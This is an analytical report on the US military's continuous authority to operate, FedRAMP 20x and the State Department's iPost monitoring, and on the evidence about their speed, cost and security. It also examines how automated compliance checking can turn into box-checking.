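According to Rise8's *cATO Manifesto* (2023), the first continuous authority to operate (cATO) went to Kessel Run, an Air Force software factory, under a memo of 18 April 2018 on ongoing authorization for agile software development. Lauren Knausenberger, the authorizing official, approved it. Bryon Kroger, who led the team with Andrew Altizer, coined the name. The first two applications, Raven and Marauder, ran on a classified network. Kessel Run could deploy new versions within hours and, by this account, produce a complete and current authorization package for each.

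Kroger later left the Air Force and founded Rise8, which works on the same kind of authorization, so the company has an interest in presenting Kessel Run as the proper version and its successors as poor copies. Rise8 does credit earlier work, including an "ATO-in-a-day" at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Federal News Network also traced the model to the Air Force, but it named the "Fast-Track ATO" process and Platform One and didn't mention Kessel Run. The claim that Kessel Run sacrificed neither speed nor security comes only from the people who ran it.

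Other organizations soon adopted the term "continuous ATO." By early 2022 the department had 29 software factories, and Jason Weiss, its chief software officer, told reporters that different services were causing confusion by using the term in different ways.

### The February 2022 memo

David McKeown, the Department of Defense's senior information security officer, tried to settle the meaning of continuous authorization to operate in a memo he signed on 2 February 2022. The memo, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, requires the authorizing official to demonstrate three competencies, so the person who normally judges other people's evidence must apply for approval.

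The first competency is continuous monitoring of the system's controls. All controls must feed into a dashboard, with automated checks running as close to real time as feasible. Manual checks can follow a slower schedule, but the monitoring plan has to include them. The dashboard may therefore show a firewall's state from a minute ago alongside training records that are months old.

The second, active cyber defense, is the ability to respond to an attack in real time or close to it. Under the memo, scanning and patching alone are not enough. The authorizing official must also stay in constant contact with the department's cyber operations units, including US Cyber Command, so that warnings about new attack methods quickly lead to action on the system.

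The third is the use of an approved DevSecOps reference design, a published blueprint for a software platform and its pipelines. It is meant to protect the software supply chain, since an attacker who can alter a common library or the pipeline doesn't have to break into the finished application. Factories whose architecture differs from the approved designs can submit their own for evaluation.

An authorizing official who thinks a system is ready for a continuous authority to operate (cATO) notifies the chief information security officer of the component, meaning the military service or defense agency. Together they present the evidence to the department's chief information security officer, who decides. An approved cATO has no expiry date and lasts as long as the organization maintains the required "real time risk posture". The ordinary authority to operate stays in place, but the cATO changes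 what the organization must do to renew that authority.

The department can revoke a cATO for reasons including poor security found by monitoring or an outside assessment, a change in the department's tolerance for risk, or an incident caused by poor security practice.

### Platform, process and people

The department later published two longer documents, a set of evaluation criteria and the *DevSecOps Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* (Smiley, 2024). MeriTalk reported that many defense agencies had found authorization to be the longest step in developing and deploying software.

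The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* reorganizes the three competencies under the headings of platform, process and people. A team of assessors reviews each heading, interviews staff, and scores what it finds. An organization can't apply for cATO until it has an ordinary authority to operate with no findings rated "High" or "Very High". The application still includes the traditional system security plan, risk assessment report, and plan of action and milestones.

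For the platform, the payroll factory would demonstrate a working dashboard and show which controls feed it. It would also supply a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software's components, and explain how it uses the list when somebody publishes a new vulnerability. The list would let the factory find, within minutes, every application that contains the date library.

For the process, the factory describes each control gate, including what opens it, what closes it and how staff respond to an alert. It must then show each gate working, but it may do so outside production or with screenshots, which is lenient. A screenshot shows only that a gate closed once, and an administrator may be able to bypass it in production. FedRAMP told assessors in its 20x pilot not to rely on such output.

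As evidence about its people, the factory submits an organization chart and training records for each role. It must also show that it separates duties, because a developer who can change a threshold can use that power to approve her own work. The team must practice responding to security incidents and closed gates, then write up what happened. These exercises are probably better evidence of competence than the training records, which may show only that someone completed an online course.

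The criteria set few numerical limits. Each component chooses its own risk tolerances, and the factory must repair critical and moderate vulnerabilities within a time the authorizing official accepts. FedRAMP, by contrast, gives cloud providers deadlines in days. The flexibility is reasonable because a payroll application and a missile launcher need different repair schedules, but cATOs from different services may represent different levels of security.

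### Software that leaves the factory

The criteria cover two cases. In the simpler one, the factory both builds and runs the software within its own authorization boundary, as in the payroll example. Monitoring can then follow a change from commit to daily use.

In the other, the factory delivers software to a system with its own authorization. The Forge, a Navy software factory, builds software for ships that each have a separate authority to operate. The factory and the ship need an agreement for passing software to the ship and test results back to the factory. They also need reciprocity, meaning the ship's official accepts the factory's assessment instead of repeating it.

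The ship's official has good reason to be careful, because the factory's gates can't establish that new software will work safely with everything else on the ship. But a second full approval removes much of the benefit. Lamb gave the example of the F-35 fighter, whose developers can make a change in an hour or two that then takes two years to reach the aircraft. The Department of Defense's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025) reports that the Naval Sea Systems Command made some progress in 2024, when it assessed and approved several software factories under a process designed for ships.

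### Red teams and revocation

An automated gate finds only what somebody programmed it to look for, so the criteria also require people to attack the system. A qualified outside party must carry out a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break in, on both the development and production environments "within 90 days and annually thereafter". The criteria don't specify when the 90 days begin. The testing includes red-team exercises, in which testers imitate a real adversary's aims and methods and may target people and procedures as well as software.

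A red team at the payroll factory might attack the pipeline instead of the application. Using a stolen administrator account, it raises the number of serious vulnerabilities allowed in a release from zero to ten. The next release contains three and passes. The dashboard correctly shows that every gate is open, and nobody notices that the limit has changed. Scanning the payroll application would not reveal the change.

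The authorizing official receives the testers' findings and the planned repairs. The criteria also call for ongoing security testing based on adversaries' real methods. This matters because, by the earlier calculation, a weakness that only the annual test can find goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the factory may release hundreds of versions in that time. *Outpaced*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends that military AI programs budget for continuous, automated red teams.

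When monitoring finds a problem, the cybersecurity service provider and the security control assessor must investigate. If the problem exceeds the agreed thresholds, either of them "may" start a review of the cATO, and the chief information security officer "may" then revoke it, but neither step is automatic. Officials need some discretion, since a brief sensor fault shouldn't halt all releases. But losing the cATO would force a software factory that releases daily to return to a much slower process, so every commander waiting for its software would have a reason to oppose revocation.

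The department tried to make revoking a cATO less disruptive. Its memo allows a system to lose its cATO temporarily but keep its ordinary authority to operate. The criteria are stricter and allow the system to return to its ordinary authority only if the previous authorizing official approves.

### The Army's policy of 2024

The U.S. Army issued its own rules on 12 December 2024. *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) requires an existing authorization, a certified platform and pipeline, and continuous monitoring of the environment where the software runs. Two companion memos from the same day, *Army Development, Security, and Operations Platform Certification* (2024) and *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024), cover the certifications.

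Certifying the platform separately lets a small team move its application to a platform the Army has already examined, instead of building and defending its own. But many applications then depend on one platform, and a weak gate there would let flawed software into all of them.

The Army also defines active cyber defense more narrowly, as automated responses that officials have approved in advance. For the payroll application, an official might approve automatically cutting off an account that downloads thousands of records at night, but have a person decide whether to shut down the whole service.

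Authorizing officials decide when a system is ready and remain "the ultimate responsible party" for keeping it within the requirements. But the Army's chief information officer decides whether to grant a cATO, on the recommendation of the Army's chief information security officer and a review board. The policy doesn't mention the department's chief information security officer, who makes the final decision under the 2022 memo. In practice, the Army seems to have treated its own approval as one stage of the process. Lamb said in 2025 that the Army had approved three software factories and that his office would make sure the department approved them too.

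### How many cATOs exist

In October 2024, more than two and a half years after his memo, McKeown said the department had not yet awarded any cATOs. MeriTalk reported that he had "three really good candidates in the pipeline", all of them DevSecOps environments. He must have meant cATOs under the 2022 memo, because the Air Force had been using the term for its own approvals since 2018.

The department's DevSecOps report of March 2025 counted more than 50 software factories, but its only information on cATO was that components had submitted several programs as "pathfinders". Later that year Lamb said the Army had nominated its three factories after struggling with the process for two years. It is unclear whether these are the three McKeown meant. No later official count appears to be public, nor does any audit by GAO or the department's inspector general of how well cATOs work.

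The March report attributes slow adoption largely to poor cooperation between security staff, developers and officials, and repeats a common complaint that authorizing officials are "biased to caution". The office that runs the cATO program sponsored the report, which may explain why it places little of the blame on the criteria. Still, the complaint about cooperation is believable. The report draws on interviews with more than 75 people in 19 software organizations and several test organizations, and an application needs evidence from security staff, developers and officials, any of whom can hold it up. The Department of Defense's *Software Modernization Implementation Plan FY25* lists increasing the use of cATO as a task and describes DevSecOps platforms and software factories as still in the early stages of adoption.

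### A label for faster approval

Some of the harshest criticism of cATO comes from Rise8, whose founder coined the term. In its manifesto, the company complains that approvals came to depend on "political favor" and on using particular technologies, and that many organizations got permission to release continuously "without doing the work", which it calls "Shadow ATO". Rise8 describes the 2022 memo as an attempt to correct these problems and wants people to stop using the term cATO.

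Rise8 has a commercial interest in this argument and gives no examples, but Weiss's complaint about inconsistent use supports part of it. The Army's policy shows why the label is attractive, by promising that applications can deploy "without completing lengthy Risk Management Framework (RMF) tasks".

The department responds that an organization must first prove its competence. The formal criteria do require some proof, and no department-level approvals had been awarded by October 2024, which suggests that they weren't being granted as favors. The objection is much stronger against the informal cATOs that services issued themselves, which the department's figure apparently doesn't include.

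Rise8 also objects to "certifying the people and the process" instead of the systems, and this disagreement is harder to resolve. Rise8 wants every release to have current evidence about its controls, as it claims Kessel Run's releases did. The department also requires monitoring of controls, but it puts much more weight on the factory's general ability. Officials can use a factory's record to help judge its next release, but the record is less useful if that release is unusual, such as when a payroll team that has always fixed calculations starts connecting the application to banks.

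Faster release isn't necessarily less safe, even if automated gates miss more flaws than a human reviewer would. Suppose a factory makes 500 changes a year and 2 percent of them, or 10, introduce a serious flaw. A slow manual review catches 95 percent of the flaws, so on average 0.5 a year get through. Approving and installing a repair takes 90 days after a flaw is discovered, which gives 45 days of known exposure a year. Automated gates catch only 90 percent, so one flaw a year gets through, but the factory installs the repair in five days. Known exposure is then five days a year, a ninth of the previous figure.

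These numbers are invented, and they count only the time after discovery. If the gates miss a type of flaw that the monitoring can't detect either, the exposure has no such limit. The case for cATO therefore depends heavily on active defense and outside testing. These are the parts that an organization seeking only faster approval has the most reason to skimp on.

### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

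On 24 September 2025 the department, which the Trump administration had by then renamed the Department of War, announced a replacement for its version of the Risk Management Framework. Katie Arrington, the acting chief information officer, had vowed for months to "blow up" the old framework, as MeriTalk reported. The Department of War criticized it for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes" and called the new one the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It has five phases:

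| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Design | Engineers build security and resilience into the system's architecture |
| Build | They implement the design as the system reaches its first usable version |
| Test | Testers validate and stress the system before it becomes fully operational |
| Onboard | The organization switches on automated monitoring at deployment |
| Operations | Dashboards and alerts support rapid detection and response |

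The construct's ten tenets are automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and authorization, DevSecOps, cyber survivability (continuing to operate under attack), training, shared services and inherited controls, operationalization (giving the people concerned a near real-time view of risk), reciprocity, and security assessments that reflect real threats. Most of these were already in the cATO memo or the evaluation criteria. The main difference is that the construct is meant for every defense system, including those not built by software factories.

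The announcement said the construct was already being implemented, but AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy* described only a two-page outline and a graphic, and reported that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and funding. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, liked the direction but asked, "Is it just a name change?" She thought the old framework had lacked enforcement and support from leaders more than good principles. Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert said that leaders always promise an end to checklists, but any process that requires evidence for each control tends to produce a checklist.

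The construct's own description supports LoGrande's suspicion. GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense* gives a longer version of the tenets, in which the training tenet calls for better training of "Risk Management Framework practitioners".

The old rules also remained in place. Instruction 8510.01, which establishes the Risk Management Framework, still appeared in CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), published in November by a defense information center, and in the references of a memo that the U.S. Army (2025) issued in December. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Library* of policies still listed it, together with the cATO memo, criteria and guide, but listed no instruction for the new construct. Some of the department's memos require a defense access card to read, so it may have issued orders that outsiders can't see. But according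 to the public record, a program seeking approval ten months after the announcement still had to follow the framework that the construct was supposed to replace.

The department did issue a binding directive on 28 July 2026 about cybersecurity service providers, which cATO depends on. It took effect immediately across the department and expires in July 2028, according to Edwards (2026) in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*. The directive requires these providers to monitor continuously, but gives them up to 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command. A factory with a cATO has to respond in or near real time, so a provider that only just meets the new minimum would be too slow.

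## What the programs achieved in speed, cost and security

Most of the published figures on 20x and cATO are about speed. The cost figures are rough, and very few people have tried to measure whether the systems became more secure. Supporters often cite faster approval as if it also proved savings and better security, but a payroll service could win approval in two months instead of a year and still cost as much to assess, and be as easy to break into, as before.

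### What the approval times measure

Porchia and Finkenstadt expect an ordinary authorization of a defense system to take 6 to 18 months, though some take 24. They drew partly on 17 interviews with Navy and Air Force staff in late 2024. They count from when the system's owner and the authorizing official draft a description of the system's purpose to when the official makes a decision. Much of the variation comes from 17 tasks in eMASS, the Defense Department's software for authorization records. These tasks can take from a few weeks to more than six months, depending largely on the quality of the documents.

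In ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook*, a working group of officials and vendors gives a wider range of 6 to 36 months, but cites no source for it and doesn't say when the period begins.

For cloud services, FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) reports that 20x pilot participants were authorized in under two months, compared with more than a year under the older route. The two figures probably cover different parts of the process. The first pilot accepted packages from 30 May 2025 and FedRAMP authorized the first services in July, so the two months must run from about the day a provider submitted its package. The older figure seems to include at least some of the time providers spent preparing documents and looking for an agency to sponsor them.

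The times measured for the two routes also end at different points. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the older agency route, in which the sponsoring agency reviewed the package and issued its own authorization to operate before FedRAMP listed the service as authorized. Under 20x, FedRAMP decides first and the agency reviews the package afterwards.

Suppose a payroll provider on the older route takes 15 months: three to find a sponsor, five to prepare, two with its assessor, three in the agency's review and two in FedRAMP's. Under 20x it skips the sponsor search, and every other step takes as long as before. The agency can now use the service after 12 months. FedRAMP's review accounts for only two of those months, so someone could report a fall from 15 months to two. The saving is actually three months, all from skipping the sponsor search and none from automation.

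Selection explains some of the remaining gain in speed. The first pilot covered only low-impact services. GAO found that in April 2023 these made up only 7 percent of the FedRAMP authorizations that major agencies were using, while moderate-impact services made up 76 percent. FedRAMP had also reviewed only half of the pilot's 26 packages by the end of September 2025, and an average over finished cases leaves out the providers still waiting. When FedRAMP tried the method on moderate-impact services, the first authorizations came 108 days after the pilot opened and went to three hand-picked providers.

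FedTech also reports that FedRAMP's average authorization time had fallen to about five weeks by late fiscal 2025, and links this to automation and streamlined reviews. The streamlining probably mattered more. Most of the services authorized in 2025 came through Rev5, and none of those packages used OSCAL, so FedRAMP had apparently become much faster at reviewing ordinary documents.

Speed under cATO is usually measured from when a developer commits a change to when it is in production, which Kessel Run's founders put at a matter of hours. This is a large gain for an airman waiting for a correction to flight pay, but it covers one release, whereas the 6 to 18 months covers approval of a whole system. A software factory still needs the ordinary authorization first, and then the cATO itself, a process the Army struggled with for two years. A factory that releases software every day would soon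 recover that time, but one that releases twice a year might never do so.

Some of the speed also comes from sharing security controls. At US Transportation Command, according to Porchia and Finkenstadt, applications on a common platform inherit about 80 percent of their controls from it, so officials assess only the remaining fifth. Inheriting controls would speed up a traditional authorization just as well. The Air Force's Fast Track process, which brings developers, security experts and assessors together for short, intensive sessions and requires fewer documents, has taken as little as five weeks without continuous authorization.

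The agencies and providers that GAO questioned named six main obstacles, including slow replies from the other parties, a shortage of staff and money at agencies, the search for a sponsor, and inconsistent assessors. Dropping the sponsor requirement removes one of these. Better data formats might help with incomplete documentation, but they won't fix slow replies from officials.

Slow approval can make a system less secure. ATARC's working group says teams often have to freeze updates and patches during the process, except fixes for critical vulnerabilities, because otherwise their reports would no longer describe the system. If approval takes a year, the official may approve software that is a year out of date.

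### What approval costs

ATARC's working group also says that long approvals raise operating costs, "sometimes in excess of $1.5 million per system". The group doesn't explain how it got this number or what it counted, so nobody can check it. The figure may still be right, but several members work for companies that sell security products and so have a reason to find the old process expensive.

GAO did explain its figures, and the explanation shows how weak they are. It asked six agencies what they had spent on sponsoring cloud services from 2020 to 2022. Five of them gave estimates covering 59 services:

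| Agency | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 (average) |
| Health and Human Services, department level | 16 | $69,000 (average) |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 (average) |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 (average) |
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |

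The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is part of Health and Human Services. The sixth agency, the Department of Labor, didn't track its costs.

Only 12 of the 59 services have their own cost estimate. For the other 47, the agency applied one average to the whole group. The agencies also counted different costs. Homeland Security and Treasury included the cost of approving their own systems that used the service, and Homeland Security also included annual assessments. For these reasons, Veterans Affairs may not spend five times as much per service as Health and Human Services, even though its estimate is five times as high.

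Eight cloud providers reported costs of $300,000 to $3.7 million each, about $12.4 million in total. One reported $367,000, which covered only the outside assessor. A small business reported $3 million, but that included staff, contractors, the assessor and rebuilding its infrastructure to meet the requirements. Four of the eight left out labor and contractors, which may well be the largest expense.

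These estimates end in 2022, before 20x existed, and would make a poor baseline for judging it. GAO warned that without consistent data, OMB wouldn't be able to tell whether it had met its goal of making FedRAMP cheaper. A company may be right that 20x halved its own costs, but there is no reliable program-wide figure to compare that with.

FedRAMP's most believable saving comes from agencies reusing each other's security assessments, which has little to do with automation. By April 2023 the program had 300 authorized services, and the 24 largest agencies were using 1,478 authorizations, or about five for each service. An agency that reuses an assessment doesn't have to pay for a full one again, even if the package consists of Word files. Automation may well save money too, but Porchia and Finkenstadt warn that it needs a substantial investment first.

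In 2009 Streufert, the State Department's security chief, said continuous monitoring had cut the cost of certifying the department's systems by 62 percent, Route Fifty reported. The department had spent $130 million on certification over six years, so a cut of that size would save about $13 million a year. That estimate leaves out the cost of building and running iPost, the department's monitoring system.

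### iPost and the 90 percent

Streufert's better-known claim was that the department had cut its high-risk vulnerabilities by 90 percent in one year. This is the strongest security result reported for continuous monitoring in the federal government. GAO spent more than a year examining the system behind it.

iPost gave points to every Windows computer on the department's main unclassified network, and more points meant more risk. A missing critical patch added 10 and a missing standard program added 5. After a grace period of six days, outdated virus definitions added 6 points a day. A computer with one missing critical patch, one missing program and virus definitions three days past the grace period would therefore score 10 + 5 + 18 = 33. iPost added up the scores at each embassy or office and divided by the number of computers, so that managers could compare a small consulate with a large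 embassy.

Each site had a dashboard with its average, its letter grade, its rank among other sites and the weaknesses that contributed to its score. An administrator could click on a patch and see which machines lacked it. Sites that stayed at C- or below for three months were supposed to get a warning letter, and 62 of the 483 sites received at least one in the year to March 2010.

The administrators mostly liked iPost. Of the 40 GAO surveyed, 31 looked at it at least once a week. Twenty had changed how they installed patches, and 16 of those said iPost had influenced the change. GAO concluded that the department was finding and fixing weaknesses on its Windows computers faster than before, and that iPost had improved the department's security.

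But the score left out routers, switches, firewalls, databases and mainframes, along with physical security, staff screening and plans for recovering from a failure. Suppose a department has 900 serious flaws on its Windows computers and 300 on everything else. Fixing 90 percent of the Windows flaws would cut the total by only about two-thirds, from 1,200 to 390, and an attacker may need only one of those that remain.

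The points were also a rough measure of risk. Officials started from each vulnerability's public severity score and applied a formula that spread the high and low scores further apart, but they didn't adjust for the department's own circumstances. A flaw on an ambassador's computer could count the same as one on a training-room computer. They acknowledged that they hadn't fully considered threats, likely harm or the chance of an attack.

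The scans were patchy too. iPost was supposed to check every computer for vulnerabilities once a week. GAO reviewed 120 weekly scans, covering 15 sites over eight weeks in 2010, and found that only 7 percent reached every Windows computer at the site, while 28 percent reached fewer than 40 percent of them. Ten of the 15 sites had at least one week in which iPost scanned no computers. Reports on the whole network put the number of computers between about 84,000 and 121,000, so the department couldn't have calculated its coverage reliably.

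Missed scans could improve a computer's score. If a computer had four vulnerabilities worth 10 points each and then dropped out of the scans, iPost eventually deleted the old results and gave it penalty points for not reporting instead. The penalty began at 5 points and rose by one a week, so the computer's vulnerability score could fall from 40 to 5 without anyone repairing it.

Scores also fell when officials curved them for fairness, moved a computer to another office's list, or granted an exception for a flaw the local staff couldn't fix. GAO therefore warned managers not to assume that a lower score meant less risk.

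State's officials rejected the suggestion that they had an incomplete picture of their threats. In Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011), the department's chief financial officer calls securing every area "impossible and impracticable". He had a point, and it was sensible to start with Windows machines, because they made up most of the network and the department already had tools that could read them. But that doesn't mean the whole department became 90 percent safer, and praise for iPost tended not to distinguish between the Windows machines and the department as a whole. A few months after the audit, the program won an award, and the SANS Institute's announcement, *U.S. Department of State Office of the CIO Wins 2011 National Cybersecurity* (2011), describes "drastic risk reductions".

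iPost appears to have gotten many Windows computers patched much sooner. This probably prevented some attacks, but nobody has published a count of break-ins before and after iPost.

### Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation

The Department of Homeland Security based its design for continuous monitoring partly on iPost. The department's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program later supplied civilian agencies with scanning tools and dashboards.

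The program had the same trouble with counting. In 2020 GAO examined the program at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. All three had generally installed the tools and reported knowing more about their networks, but none had met all the key requirements, and the tools didn't count their hardware accurately. In 2021 Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department's dashboard held less than half of the required data about its equipment.

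### The theft of officials' email in 2023

In May and June 2023 a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China. The messages were in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

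The group had a secret signing key that Microsoft used to issue digital tokens, which prove who a user is. Anyone with the key could forge these tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and hadn't finished automating the job. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts as well. When the Board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

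OMB requires agencies to use cloud services that FedRAMP has authorized. But authorization doesn't establish that a provider replaces every old key on time, or that its servers would reject a forged token. The Board recommended that NIST revise SP 800-53 to better address risks to cloud identity systems, which suggests that a provider might have met the catalog's requirements and still been open to this attack. It also wanted the government to be able to order special reviews of authorized services after especially serious incidents.

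Automated checks could have helped if they had covered the retirement dates of signing keys. Software can easily list every key past its date, and this key was more than two years overdue. The Board thought an alert about aging keys would have kept it from being valid in 2023. That may be optimistic, because Microsoft had deliberately stopped replacing keys manually, so at least some of its staff already knew the keys were aging. An alert that customers or FedRAMP could also see would have been harder to ignore.

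Checking the tokens themselves looks more promising, because Microsoft's system accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. Google records many of the tokens it issues and can check a token against that record when someone presents it.

The State Department discovered the theft. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to monitor a log of who opened which mailbox, and on 16 June the rule triggered several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been mistaken for normal use, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft. They had access to the log only because the department paid for a more expensive license.

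This is a success for continuous monitoring, though of a different kind from iPost. The rule monitored activity in the department's email, whether or not Microsoft's controls were in order on paper. But it detected the intrusion late, since the group had broken in during May and had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks in total.

The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a chain of errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft. The case does not prove that continuous authorization is safer than periodic authorization, because a continuous scheme would also have missed the problem if it never checked the signing keys.

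### The comparison nobody has made

No public study appears to compare breaches or repair times under continuous and periodic authorization. In 2025 Porchia and Finkenstadt still listed a comparison of traditional, Fast Track and cATO approvals as future work. They suggested measuring approval times, compliance ratings and use of resources, none of which would show whether attackers got in less often.

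Breaches are the most important outcome, but they are too rare for a study to show quickly whether continuous monitoring reduces them. Suppose 2 percent of cloud services suffer a serious breach each year under the old regime and continuous monitoring halves that to 1 percent. A study would need about 2,300 services in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. FedRAMP has somewhat more than 500 services on Rev5. Even if it put half of them under each regime, the study would take around nine years.

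Measuring repair times would produce an answer much sooner, because every service has plenty of vulnerabilities. The measurement would have to run from when a flaw is published until every affected machine is repaired. If it started when the provider discovered the flaw, as FedRAMP's old deadlines did, up to a month of delay would go uncounted for a provider that scanned monthly.

A study would also need the same outside testers for both groups. Providers that look harder find more problems, so a continuously monitored service may be safer than others yet report more vulnerabilities and incidents. The testers could plant harmless faults, such as an idle account or an open port, and record how long each provider takes to notice and fix them. They should put some of the faults where the provider's tools don't normally look.

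The groups would have to be alike at the start, which rules out comparing 20x pilot participants with everybody else. The fairest method would be to randomize the order in which existing providers switch to the new rules, then compare those that have switched with those still waiting. FedRAMP's new vulnerability rules would have been a good opportunity for this, but all Rev5 providers have the same deadline of 7 December 2026. Those that switched early chose to, and were probably already good at managing vulnerabilities.

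## How automated compliance became box-checking

Box-checking means meeting a requirement on paper when the protection it is meant to ensure is missing or unknown. Supporters of continuous authorization expected it to end box-checking. MeriTalk reported that George Lamb of the Defense Department called the traditional authority to operate a "checkbox" and said a continuous one could help prove a system's security at any moment.

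Frequent checks do help with one kind of box-checking, the rush to tidy up before an inspection. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) cites a payment-card assessor who often saw companies put off repairs, then have one or two people work full-time to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A company can't easily put off repairs this way if a script checks its servers every day.

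But automated compliance can still become box-checking in four other ways. The check may test something easier to measure than the protection itself. The systems that matter may fall outside its scope. Someone may generate text just to fill in a form. The reviewer may have an incentive to approve.

### What can go wrong under perfect compliance

Earlier researchers mostly studied why organizations fail to comply. Stevens and colleagues assumed an organization followed its standard exactly, then looked for the security problems it would still have. They examined three US standards: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax information, the card industry's rules for payment data (PCI DSS), and the electricity industry's rules on system security.

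Six researchers, with an average of 14 years of security experience, first read the tax standard line by line, working independently. They logged every phrase that might cause a problem and kept only the problems that all six accepted. Smaller teams then went through the other two standards. The researchers rated the probability and severity of each problem and combined the two into a risk level.

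Four practitioners then reviewed 49 of the 148 problems. Two were compliance officials at New York City Cyber Command, one came from an organization on the card industry's standards council, and one had helped write the electricity standards. They confirmed a problem if they had seen it in practice, and called it plausible if they hadn't but thought it could occur elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
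|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The practitioners confirmed 73 percent of the problems they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for all 148 because the researchers deliberately gave them the riskiest ones first. The rate also varies greatly by standard. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine problems and explained that other grid standards, which the researchers hadn't examined, help protect the same systems. The evidence is therefore good for the tax and card standards and fairly weak for the grid.

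NIST objected that nobody meant such standards as checklists, but all four practitioners had seen auditors use them that way. New York's team spent about four months preparing for three auditors, who visited in early 2018 and went through the tax standard line by line.

Automation weakens this objection further, because a rule engine applies only the conditions somebody wrote, while a human auditor can notice something odd that the standard doesn't mention. The findings are also relevant to the federal catalog, SP 800-53, because the IRS had copied the section with about half of the tax standard's problems from older versions of it. NIST has since revised the catalog twice, partly to remove ambiguity.

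A later survey suggests that many practitioners share these doubts. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues questioned 40 security professionals in six sectors, including healthcare, finance and government, for *Above and Beyond* (2022). Only 10 thought compliance was enough to establish even baseline security, and 37 said their organizations had added measures they believed their standards didn't require. The researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts, so these proportions may not hold for the whole industry. Some participants could also have a low opinion of compliance because their organizations follow the standards badly.

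### Checks that test a stand-in

The 2016 card standard relied on antivirus software to protect systems from malware. Software can easily confirm that every server has a current antivirus program, but this doesn't show that the servers are safe, because some malware gets past such programs. The card expert rated this problem plausible but not confirmed, since organizations with other defenses depend less on antivirus. A company that did only what this part of the standard required would have passed without those other defenses.

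The tax standard's rule for destroying storage media had a similar weakness. It required staff to check every third item to make sure the data was gone. Suppose an agency destroys 29 old memory sticks holding 4 gigabytes each and one drive holding 10,000. The drive contains about 99 percent of the data, but there is a two-in-three chance that nobody checks it, and even then the agency can truthfully record that it checked a third of its media.

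A good score sometimes reflects worse security. The tax standard required staff to change their passwords regularly, although research had shown that this encourages people to write the new ones down near their desks. An agency that followed this harmful rule would get a full score from a script that checked password ages.

The most common remedy is to add other protections. Participants in the 2022 survey reported measures such as multifactor authentication, regular reviews of who has access, and searches for intruders whom automated tools may have missed. They generally preferred measures that needed little human involvement, but thought measures worked better when somebody frequently reassessed them. An organization that favors measures needing little involvement will tend to neglect this reassessment.

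FedRAMP has tried another remedy in 20x. For each Key Security Indicator, a Class C provider must have at least two automated methods of verifying and validating its results, and a Class D provider at least four. This helps if the methods fail for different reasons. If two methods each miss 20 percent of faults independently, together they miss only 4 percent. But the rule doesn't require the methods to use different sources, and if both rely on the phone-registration field from the earlier example, both will miss the old login page.

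### Systems outside the scope

The card standard applied only to the part of a company's network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security on its other machines. An attacker could break into an unprotected office computer and try to move from there into the card network. Stevens and colleagues thought this would seldom happen but could do critical damage. They also point out that auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant in September 2013, two months before its huge data breach.

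A standard's scope can depend on the source of the data as well as on networks. Under the tax standard, an agency could stop protecting a piece of tax information if it replaced the IRS's copy with identical information from another source. The researchers rated this an extremely high risk because either copy is equally useful to a thief.

The electricity rules apply in full only to the largest power producers, and smaller ones follow fewer controls. The grid expert worried that attackers could use public information to find the smaller facilities and attack them where the rules didn't require protection.

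A scope can also be too narrow because nobody knows what the organization has. The tax standard required an inventory of devices but no comparison with the devices that ought to be there, so an attacker's machine could stay on the network or even be listed in the inventory as a legitimate device. The coverage bounds worked out earlier don't help if the total comes from the inventory. iPost's score had a related gap because it left out routers and databases.

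New York's team addressed this problem with a tool that alerts its security staff whenever a new device joins the network. Automation was the right remedy here, and the researchers also recommended it for finding card numbers that a company has stored where it shouldn't. The standard let assessors search just a sample of systems. If one of a company's 200 systems held stray card numbers, assessors who sampled 20 had a 90 percent chance of missing it. Because card numbers have a well-known format, software could search all 200.

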